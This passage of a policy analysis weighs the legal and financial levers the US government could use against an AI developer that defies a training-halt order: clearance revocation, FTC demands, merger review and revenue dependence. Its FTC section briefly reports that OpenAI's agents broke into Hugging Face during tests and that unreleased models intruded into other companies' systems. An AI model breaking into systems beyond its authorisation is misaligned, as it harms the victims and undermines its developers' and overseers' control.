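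The firms that fought got relief quickly. Perkins Coie sued on 11 March 2025, won a temporary order the next day and won a final ruling on 2 May, 52 days after it filed. Masnick (2026), in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, says the firms that settled have had new disputes with Trump as a result of their deals. But he also relays the legal commentator David Lat's view that things had not gone badly for those firms, and he doubts that much of the promised free work has been done.

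On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit it would drop its appeal (CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders targeting law*). It reversed that decision the next day, and the court let the appeal continue. The department then asked the judges to examine the orders section by section, so that some parts could survive even if others were struck down (Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*).

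At the hearing on 14 May, the government concentrated on the president's power over clearances, where it has the strongest precedent. The panel had apparently not ruled by 19 November. That day the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, said he could imagine an appeal to the Supreme Court, particularly if the judges were divided (Simson's *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (2026)).

### Why judges usually defer

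The precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his labourer's job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissals and some other penalties. The Supreme Court held that the board could not decide whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance, because Congress had not clearly given it that power.

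The Court reasoned that officials deciding on a clearance have to predict whether someone might reveal secrets, and that an outside body is poorly placed to judge that prediction. It also said that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance", which the 10th Circuit repeated a few months later in *Hill v. Department of Air Force* (1988).

Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, argues that officials and scholars have read the decision too broadly. The case was about what Congress had authorised a particular board to review, but the Court also discussed the president's constitutional powers, and later governments have relied on that discussion. Many courts have also extended *Egan*. In *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990), the Ninth Circuit refused to hear a contractor employee's claim that revoking her clearance had violated her due process rights.

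National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* describes several recent rulings:

- In *Mowery* (2022), the Fourth Circuit applied *Egan* to a CIA assessment that the agency had not called a clearance decision, because it made the same kind of prediction about trustworthiness.
- In *Shiba* (2026), the Seventh Circuit threw out a claim that officials had used security as an excuse to retaliate against a job applicant, because judging the excuse would have meant judging the security decision.
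- In *Gonzales* (2026), the Ninth Circuit allowed a disability claim by a nuclear facility's security officer, because the decision concerned his physical fitness for the job and not his reliability with secrets.

Constitutional claims have a better chance, though courts disagree about them. Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, sued after Trump revoked his clearance in March 2025. The government admitted skipping the usual process but argued that courts could not review the decision. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali rejected that argument and temporarily blocked the move. He found that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the "sole reason" for the revocation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Trump effort to yank whistleblower attorney's security clearance* (2025). The government appealed, and the D.C. Circuit heard the case alongside the law firms'.

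Clement argued that Trump had skipped the 13-step analysis officials usually apply to a clearance (Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026)). His argument distinguishes a president punishing a whole firm from an official assessing one person. Two of the three judges asked whether the government's position would also let a president deny clearances to a group because he dislikes it or because of its racial makeup. The third, Neomi Rao, who later joined the September ruling against Anthropic, questioned whether precedent lets the court decide the clearance dispute at all.

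A company might instead argue that the agency broke its own rules. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit held that intelligence agencies had to follow their own dismissal procedures even though their directors have broad discretion over whom to dismiss (Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*), and the government has asked the full court to reconsider. But the rule on invalidating a facility clearance contains almost no procedure for a court to enforce.

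Trump's orders against law firms were easy to challenge in court because he announced his motives and nobody assessed the lawyers individually. An AI developer would have a much harder case if the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carefully reviewed its security and recorded a plausible risk, even if officials had ordered the review because they were angry with the developer.

### Suspending an AI developer's clearance

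If a developer defied a halt order and DCSA invalidated its facility clearance the same day, the developer could not win new classified contracts, but its customer agencies would decide whether its existing work continued. Some may well let it continue, since the Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after trying to drop the model.

Revoking the clearance would be harder to justify, because a developer can defy a halt order and still protect the government's secrets. DCSA could argue that the developer no longer meets the requirements of lawful conduct or acceptable risk. Agencies could also cancel the developer's classified contracts. DCSA could then terminate the clearance because the developer no longer needed it, without accusing the company of wrongdoing.

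If the developer lost its clearance, its cleared employees would generally remain eligible for up to two years, but they could not use their clearances without a cleared employer and a job that requires access. A defence contractor could offer them both. If they left, replacing them might take the developer months, even if it got its own clearance back.

We can use invented figures to compare these losses with the value of a training run. If the developer earns $400 million a year from classified work, it loses about $1.1 million a day, or $197 million over 180 days. If it also spends $50 million on replacing staff, the total is $247 million, about 8 percent of the $3 billion value of the hypothetical run in the first section.

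A commercial training run would continue while the company's clearance was suspended, because the engineers do not need clearances, the data is unclassified and the chips are in an ordinary data centre. A suspension would put much more pressure on a small company that sells mainly to intelligence agencies than on a frontier developer with millions of paying customers.

### If frontier training moved into classified facilities

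A developer might move its training into a classified facility to use secret data or to protect its weights from foreign spies. The government would then have much more control over the training run, because DCSA or the customer agency would have to authorise the computer system and could withdraw that authorisation. If it did, the developer would have to stop the computation on that system and could not accept a penalty and finish the run there instead.

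A developer that trained a model on classified data could also lose the model. Officials would probably treat the weights as classified, because the model might reproduce that data. If DCSA ended the developer's clearance, the developer would have to give up the weights, and could face prosecution if it kept them. It could resume training elsewhere from a copy it saved before using any classified data, but it would lose everything the model had learned since then.

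*Egan* would make a quick court order less likely, because judges defer most to officials' decisions about who may handle classified information. Officials would have less protection if the developer used the facility only for its physical security and the weights remained unclassified, because the dispute would then be mostly about the terms of a contract.

Such a move would delay the developer and shrink its team. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, and the people working on the run would also need personal clearances. These are generally limited to citizens, so the rules would exclude permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule does not affect. In the earlier example of a 120-person team, 36 were neither citizens nor permanent residents. If another 12 held green cards, the developer would lose 48 people before training began.

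A developer that wants to be able to refuse a halt order therefore has a strong reason to train outside classified facilities. The government might have to persuade it to move in by offering something the developer cannot easily get elsewhere, such as secret data, a large supply of electricity or better protection against theft.

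## Antitrust investigations and merger review

Antitrust and consumer-protection law applies to every frontier developer, including those that do no classified work and so have no facility clearance to lose. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce federal antitrust law. The FTC also polices unfair and deceptive practices, and it is using that power, not its antitrust authority, in its 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI.

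### What the agencies can do before they sue

The FTC can demand information before it accuses anyone of breaking the law. Its main tool is the civil investigative demand (CID), which can require documents, written answers and testimony. The U.S. Code (2011) lets the agency send one to anybody it has reason to believe may hold relevant information, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing.

The FTC can also order companies to file special reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. It uses these orders to study a whole market (The Legal 500, *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay*, 2026), but companies must still answer them.

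Companies planning a large merger must notify both the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait before closing, usually for 30 days (FTC, 2024). During that time, either agency can issue a "second request" for more information, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies substantially comply, according to *Merger Investigations*.

| Tool | What it demands | If the company refuses |
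|---|---|---|
| CID | Documents, written answers or testimony | The FTC can ask a court to order compliance, and defying the court is contempt |
| Section 6(b) order | Written reports | The same, plus a daily penalty that starts 30 days after a notice of default |
| Second request | Documents and data about a merger | The companies cannot legally close the deal |

Only the second request carries serious consequences for a company that refuses to comply, even without a court order. Congress set the daily penalty for ignoring a 6(b) order at $100, and inflation adjustments have raised it to several hundred dollars, which is tiny for a frontier developer.

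A company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel a demand for information, but the agency's commissioners decide the petition (FTC (2025)). Only two commissioners voted on the FTC's latest 6(b) orders in October 2026, and one of them, chairman Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force. An official deciding a developer's petition could therefore also be pressing that developer to halt a training run.

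Courts occasionally step in earlier. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's speech. The FTC appealed.

Answering a demand for information takes a lot of work. The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026) describes the October orders, which gave nine companies 45 days to report on how they set prices and workers' pay. The orders cover chats, texts, employees' own devices and what staff typed into AI chatbots. A similar order to a frontier developer could require it to search years of its researchers' messages. The FTC must protect confidential material but can share it with other enforcement agencies.

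It normally keeps investigations secret too, but its commissioners can disclose one when they think the public interest requires it. This gives them some control over when investors start to worry.

Many cases end in a negotiated consent order. The company does not have to admit liability, but it gives up its right to judicial review and faces civil penalties if it breaks the order. In 2021, for example, the photo app developer Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

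### The partnership study and the Microsoft inquiry

In January 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, could distort competition. The companies had to hand over their agreements and explain how the partnerships affected decisions such as product releases.

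The FTC published its staff report on 17 January 2025 (FTC (2025)), almost a year after sending the orders and three days before Trump took office. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of the developers' revenue, rights to be consulted, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. They warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers.

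Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, thought the facts were useful but dissented from the section on possible harm to competition, which he considered speculative. Zweifel-Keegan quotes him in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* as wanting to give the AI industry "the space to realize its full potential". The FTC is not known to have sued over any of the three partnerships.

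US regulators began investigating Microsoft in November 2024. They are looking at whether its licensing terms and product bundles lock customers in. In their first demand, they asked for data going back to 2016, including the cost of training models and shortages of data-centre capacity, according to News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices*. About a third of the questions concerned AI, including whether Microsoft had dropped its own AI projects because of its investment in OpenAI.

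The FTC also questioned at least six of Microsoft's competitors in early 2026 (Sophia, *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices, questions rivals*). More details of the inquiry emerged on 1 June (Kim 2026, *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook*). The agency does not appear to have filed a case in the two years since the inquiry began. Microsoft has had to disclose a great deal in that time, but nobody has ordered it to change its business.

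### The 2026 investigation of AI developers

On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. The official named Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that tests AI models and had helped both companies analyse safety incidents (CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The official said Ferguson's existing concerns about the companies became more urgent after OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

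On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

#### Its legal basis

The FTC has no general power to make AI safe, although many news reports describe this as an investigation into AI safety. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and Section 20, which authorises civil investigative demands (CIDs). A spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The CIDs alone would not have shown whether this was a consumer-protection or an antitrust investigation, because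 the agency's antitrust staff can use them too.

A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. For instance, the FTC could call it deception if a developer advertised strong safeguards that it knew did not work. That may be why the agency asked for marketing materials.

Unfairness is harder to prove. The FTC has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed a company, but the FTC would need to connect it to consumers, perhaps through stolen or exposed user data.

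Ferguson has argued for a strict reading of this test. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews, because he thought the agency had not shown enough injury. The FTC cancelled the order in 2025. His dissent conflicts less with his present position than it seems to, because Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests.

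In a speech on 25 September, Ferguson objected to describing AI agents as if they had wills of their own. He said audit trails showed the systems carrying out instructions, and suggested that the developers who gave those instructions should be liable for the harm (The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*). He also wanted to use existing law before asking Congress for anything new.

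The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. But the agency generally gets a penalty for a Section 5 violation only if a company breaks an earlier order or an FTC rule. A first case would more likely end in an order to change certain practices.

Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC could also enforce the promises that developers made in the White House accord of 29 September. The accord is not binding, but a company that publicly claims to follow safety practices and then doesn't may be deceiving its customers. A developer that had promised to stop training under certain conditions could face the same claim if it kept training. The FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers.

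#### The demand for testimony

On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Anthropic had warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. Curi (2026) writes in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demand appears to confirm another of the company's warnings, that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny.

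The evidence for that is thin. OpenAI received a similar demand for documents, and the FTC says it has sent demands for testimony to individuals at other AI companies. The agency had also announced almost four weeks earlier that it planned to question executives. But the timing was inconvenient for Anthropic, and officials who wanted to embarrass a company before a share sale could do the same thing on purpose.

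The demand did not stop the sale, and Anthropic's shares began trading 24 days later. As of 4 November, the FTC had taken no formal action against either developer and had set no public date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

### Nvidia's and SpaceX's takeovers

Two large takeovers in 2026 show how much merger reviews can differ in length. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought the coding assistant Cursor.

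| | Nvidia and Hugging Face | SpaceX and Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $12.93 billion | $60 billion |
| Announced | Early September 2026 | Option in April 2026, final agreement in mid-June |
| Date of merger filing | Not public | Not public |
| Review | Justice Department asking about competition | Regulatory procedures finished by 13 August |
| Second request | None announced | None announced |
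| Outcome | Pending; Nvidia expects to close in the first half of 2027 | Completed on 14 August |

SpaceX completed its acquisition of Cursor only about two months after the final agreement, according to Business Standard's *Elon Musk's SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of AI startup Cursor*. SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026) reports that the regulatory process had ended by the day before closing. Regulators probably did not issue a second request, because the in-depth review that follows usually takes several months (Applied Antitrust (2025)).

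The companies kept working together during the wait. Cursor had arranged in April to train models in xAI's data centres, and the two launched a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July. Companies must remain independent until a merger closes, but they can still work together under an ordinary contract.

SpaceX would have owed $10 billion if the deal had been terminated, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Cracks A $60B Deal Within Days Of Nasdaq Debut*. With that much at risk, even a small chance of losing a deal is expensive. If defying a halt order raised the chance of termination by 30 percentage points, the expected cost would be

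0.3 × $10 billion = $3 billion,

as much as the training run in the first section's example was worth. This leaves out the value of the acquisition itself.

Agencies can also speed up a deal. In June the FTC ended the waiting period early for Musk's purchase of Mesh Optical Technologies, which makes optical components for data centres (Asianet Newsable, *Elon Musk Secures FTC Clearance to Acquire SpaceX Alumni Startup Mesh Optical*, 2026). Early clearance is common for deals that raise no competition concerns, so it is not evidence of favouritism, but companies in a hurry value it.

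Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face is slower and raises a more obvious competition question. Justice Department officials have asked whether it would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia already dominates AI chips, and it could in theory make Hugging Face work better with its own chips than with competitors'. Chief executive Jensen Huang has promised to keep the site open to all of them.

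These questions are part of a wider investigation that began under Biden. Officials are also examining whether Nvidia gave more of its scarce AI chips to customers who bought its other products, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. They have looked at a 2025 deal in which Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its engineers instead of buying the company. Such a deal can avoid the waiting period for takeovers, but the agencies can still investigate it afterwards.

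Nvidia's shares fell 1 percent after the news (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*). Because Nvidia is worth trillions, the fall erased more market value than the $12.9 billion price of Hugging Face, but its shares often move this much in a day for no clear reason. There is no sign that Trump was involved in the investigation.

### Approval in return for something else

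Officials have sometimes used merger approval to get things that have little to do with competition. In the winter of 1963–64, President Lyndon Johnson held up a merger of two Houston banks until John Jones, who ran the *Houston Chronicle* and had an interest in one of the banks, promised in writing that the newspaper would support Johnson. His recorded telephone calls document the bargain.

A more disputed case is Skydance's takeover of Paramount, the owner of CBS. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve transfers of broadcast licences, cleared the deal in July 2025. Earlier that month, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump over a CBS interview. Skydance also promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS and to have no diversity programmes.

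Paramount said the settlement was unrelated to the approval. FCC chairman Brendan Carr also denied a connection, and welcomed Skydance's promises as a way to restore trust in the news. Senator Richard Blumenthal says Carr's handling of media cases and the merger has undermined freedom of speech. He has threatened subpoenas once Democrats take over his committee in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records*. The settlement's timing is suspicious but does not prove a bargain. The approval is much more clearly linked to Skydance's promises, which the FCC cited in its decision.

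Congress told the FCC to consider the "public interest", which is broad enough to allow such promises. Antitrust agencies are supposed to consider only competition. In June 2025, however, the FTC let the advertising company Omnicom buy its competitor Interpublic on condition that it would not coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics. The agency said this would prevent collusion among the remaining large advertising companies. Critics saw it as a favour to conservative media. Both could be true, since a boycott agreed between competitors can be an antitrust problem and the administration also wanted to protect its allies.

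The FTC could try something similar with a developer that wanted to buy another company, by making a pause in training a condition of approval. The agency would have to explain how the pause related to competition. But if the developer accepted the condition in a consent order, it would have an enforceable legal duty to pause, which no federal statute clearly creates today.

### Protection for companies that slow down together

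Antitrust law can also hinder a halt. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. If developers agreed to delay their models, the agencies or a customer could accuse them of restricting competition. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution-control technology, and the carmakers settled.

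Good intentions might not protect the developers. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that a group cannot justify such a restriction by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

The Justice Department can reduce this risk by issuing a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. The letter does not stop states or private companies from suing, and private plaintiffs can win triple damages. A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Neither would force a defiant developer to stop, but an approved agreement for everyone to pause might persuade a developer that refuses mainly because it fears competitors would overtake it.

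### Pressing a developer during a training run

Suppose a developer refuses a halt order with 90 days of training left. If the FTC sends it a civil investigative demand, the developer can ask for more time, negotiate over which documents to produce and petition the commissioners. If it still refuses to comply with the demand, the FTC has to go to court. The training run could easily finish first, and complying would not require the developer to stop training.

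If the developer is also waiting to close a takeover, the agency reviewing the deal can issue a second request. If the developer needs 120 days to comply, the earliest closing date is 120 + 30 = 150 days away, 60 days after the run ends. The developer could finish its model and complete the purchase later if the seller was willing to wait. It would have more reason to give in if its agreement with the seller expired before the deal could close.

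A developer with no pending deal or share sale has much less to fear from these agencies. The FTC could ask a judge to stop the run as an unfair practice, but it would need evidence that a model consumers cannot use is likely to harm them. The incidents of 2026, in which unreleased models broke into other companies' systems, make that claim more plausible.

The investigation might be more useful for learning about the training run. The FTC's demand to Microsoft shows that the agency can ask about training costs and data-centre capacity. Officials could learn from a developer's answers which cloud company supplies its chips, and therefore where another lever might work faster.

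## How much each developer depends on the government

Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue and about a fifth of the revenue of SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. Both figures come from the companies' IPO prospectuses. The percentage is unknown for the other frontier developers, although accounting rules help narrow the possible range.

A company's own contracts are only part of its dependence on the government. A developer with almost no government sales may still rent its chips from companies that sell a great deal to the government.

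### Anthropic

The figure of less than 1 percent appeared in a confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus, according to Mint. It covers contracts with government agencies, so it may leave out some of what agencies spend on Claude through other companies' platforms, and it would leave out defence contractors that use Claude in their own work. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, 1 percent of which is $332 million, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

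Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers.

Anthropic warns investors of risks well beyond lost contracts. It says the government's attitude could affect its commercial customers and partners, and that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the February order and the supply-chain risk designation. It also says that export restrictions like those of June could return. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, and includes possible nationalisation among the political risks.

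Companies exaggerate dangers in their prospectuses because investors can sue them for omitting a serious risk. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover threats to its business, so the inclusion of a warning is weak evidence that the harm is likely. These warnings deserve more weight than most because the government had already taken both of the actions they describe.

### xAI and SpaceX

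The US government provided 25.2 percent of SpaceX's revenue in 2023, 24.2 percent in 2024 and 20.9 percent (about $3.9 billion) in 2025, according to *One Number From SpaceX's Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (Phillips, 2026). SpaceX's total revenue includes the past revenue of xAI and the social network X (Washington Technology, *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions*, 2026), so the rocket and satellite business alone depends on the government even more. Agencies' purchases from SpaceX include AI products (Phillips, *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam*, 2026), but xAI's own government revenue is unknown.

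The 2025 percentage is probably out of date. SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.58 billion, and its AI division earned $7.56 billion of that, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). Most of the AI money came from renting computing capacity to Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI (Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) compares the business to a cloud provider's). If government revenue had stayed at its 2025 level, its share of the quarter would have been

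($3.9 billion / 4) / $14.58 billion = 6.7%.

Even if it had doubled, the share would have been only about 13 percent. But the government could still withdraw at least as much money as before, and SpaceX told investors that good relationships with federal agencies are critical to its business.

SpaceX also needs licences from the Federal Aviation Administration for its launches and from the Federal Communications Commission for the radio frequencies used by Starlink, its satellite internet service. Starlink's adjusted profit in 2025 was $7.1 billion, more than the $6.6 billion for SpaceX as a whole, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*. Officials who wanted to press xAI could therefore start by putting pressure on SpaceX's satellite business.

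Brazil has already put pressure on one of Musk's companies by acting against another. After X defied orders to suspend several accounts, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the assets of SpaceX's Starlink in 2024. Brazil eventually seized $3.3 million from the two businesses, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). X and SpaceX, which were separate at the time, are now one company.

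The US government would find it hard to do without SpaceX. In 2025 the company flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy launches in the main military launch programme, and all five American cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station. When Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts during their public quarrel in June 2025, officials reportedly reviewed them and concluded that most were too important to end.

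### OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI that had the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for fighting, logistics, intelligence and automated decision-making. All four contracts provide for the companies and the Pentagon to exchange information as well as money and software.

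On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection (Edwards, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, 2026). The Pentagon did not give prices, and an official said some of the formal contracts were still to come (Los Angeles Times, *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, 2026).

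These agreements allow "lawful operational use", a phrase similar to the wording Anthropic had rejected, but OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon would not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said after the May announcement that guardrails were negotiable. A developer can apparently publicise limits close to Anthropic's and keep its Pentagon work, though the public cannot easily judge whether OpenAI's limits restrict the Pentagon as much as Anthropic wanted.

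The companies are also competing for ordinary office use. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to civilian agencies for $1 per agency for a year, while Google charged 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. They presumably wanted the customer and its later purchases more than the immediate revenue, so the government's share of a company's revenue can understate how much the company values the relationship.

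Google and Microsoft also share a Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon and Oracle, which dates from December 2022 and is worth up to $9 billion over several years. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so even if Google received the full $9 billion in a single year, it would be only about 2 percent of Alphabet's revenue.

US accounting rules require listed companies to disclose any customer that provides at least 10 percent of revenue, and they count the federal government as one customer, so SpaceX had to report the government's share of its revenue. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are not known to have reported the government as a customer of that size, so its share is probably below 10 percent at each. Nvidia has customers that large, but they appear to be private-sector companies. OpenAI is privately owned and does not have to publish such figures.

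Meta has the weakest contractual ties to the Pentagon. It did not receive a $200 million contract in July 2025 and was not among the eight companies in May. Almost all its revenue comes from advertising, and agencies can use its open Llama models without paying it. Antitrust litigation is a more likely source of pressure. The Federal Trade Commission lost a case against Meta in November 2025 and appealed, and officials can decide whether to pursue that appeal or settle. Google faces similar pressure because the Justice Department won antitrust cases over its search engine and advertising technology.

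The table also covers Amazon and Nvidia, which matter here mainly as suppliers. An entry of "Unknown" does not mean that the company refuses to disclose the information.

| Company | Government share of revenue | Defence and intelligence work | Foreign capacity and US licences | Pending deals or share sales, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under 1% (2026 prospectus) | $200 million ceiling, July 2025; excluded from Pentagon work since March 2026 | Not on the UAE exemption list; planned capacity unknown | Listed on 19 November |
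| OpenAI | Unknown | $200 million ceiling, July 2025; classified networks, 2026 | Stargate UAE, exempt; otherwise unknown | Private funding round; may list in 2027 |
| Google | Unknown, probably under 10% | $200 million ceiling, July 2025; classified networks, May 2026; shared cloud contract | Exempt in the UAE; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown, probably under 10% | Not in either group of contracts; other work unknown | Exempt in the UAE; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
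| xAI (SpaceX) | 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025; xAI alone unknown | $200 million ceiling, July 2025; classified networks, May 2026; military launches | 500 MW planned in Saudi Arabia, licence needed; exempt in the UAE | Possible merger with Tesla |
| Microsoft | Unknown, probably under 10% | Classified networks, May 2026; shared cloud contract | UAE sites, exempt; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
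| Amazon | Unknown, probably under 10% | Classified networks, May 2026; shared cloud contract | UAE sites, exempt; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
| Nvidia | Unknown, probably under 10% | Nemotron AI models for classified networks, May 2026 | Needs licences to sell many of its chips abroad | Hugging Face, $12.93 billion |

The possible Tesla merger is at an early stage. Musk said on 20 October that both companies had formed special committees to study it, and shareholders would have to approve any deal. If it goes ahead, regulators would review the merger, and a dispute over xAI could then affect Tesla as well.

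### The value of a contract and the cost of a shutdown

A company's run rate is its recent revenue multiplied up to a full year. Reuters reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in one year, the contract would have been worth

$200 million / $65,000 million ≈ 0.3%

of annual revenue. Anthropic takes in that much in about 27 hours. Because the agreement ran for two years, the average would have been about half as large. The same ceiling is about 0.4 percent of OpenAI's revenue, using the $50 billion run rate in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in late September, but that may have been OpenAI's projection for the end of the year. At $70 billion, the result is 0.3 percent.

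An export-control letter can cost far more. Suppose the government blocks a company's best models for 18 days, as it did to Anthropic in June. Let R be the company's revenue per day, s the share of sales that normally comes from those models, and k the fraction of that spending that customers move to the company's other models. The lost revenue is

L = 18 × R × s × (1 − k).

Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), and $16.96 billion in the third. That gives an R of about $127 million a day for the second quarter and $184 million a day for the third. The share of sales that comes from the best models isn't public, so the table's values for s and k are assumptions.

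| Assumed share of sales | Second-quarter revenue, nobody switches | Third-quarter revenue, nobody switches | Third-quarter revenue, half the spending switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $229 million | $332 million | $166 million |
| 25% | $574 million | $830 million | $415 million |
| 50% | $1,147 million | $1,659 million | $830 million |

If the share is 25 percent and no customers switch, a shutdown at the third-quarter rate would cost about four times the full Pentagon contract. Anthropic probably lost much less in June, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could return to the older models they had just been using. Its revenue grew 47 percent in the next quarter. A letter that arrived six months after a release would do more damage, because customers would have built products around the model by then.

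In the first section's invented example, export controls cost a developer $60 million a day. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, that would be about a third of its sales. A loss that large is possible if the letter covers its most popular models, but it is at the high end if customers can easily switch to older ones.

Lost sales would hurt profits quickly because much of Anthropic's spending is fixed. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the company's cloud commitments with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Its infrastructure and computing costs were about $5 billion in the third quarter. But an order that blocked its sales would also idle some of the chips that serve customers, and Anthropic could try to use them to add computing power to a training run.

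### Dependence through suppliers

Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments to its partners, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). It must pay the three big cloud companies its minimum commitments whether or not it uses the capacity. The annual amounts in the table are based on the assumption that it spreads its payments evenly from 2026 to the end of each agreement.

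| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Roughly per year | Classified-network agreement in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 | $14 billion | Yes |
| Amazon | $110 billion through 2036 | $10 billion | Yes |
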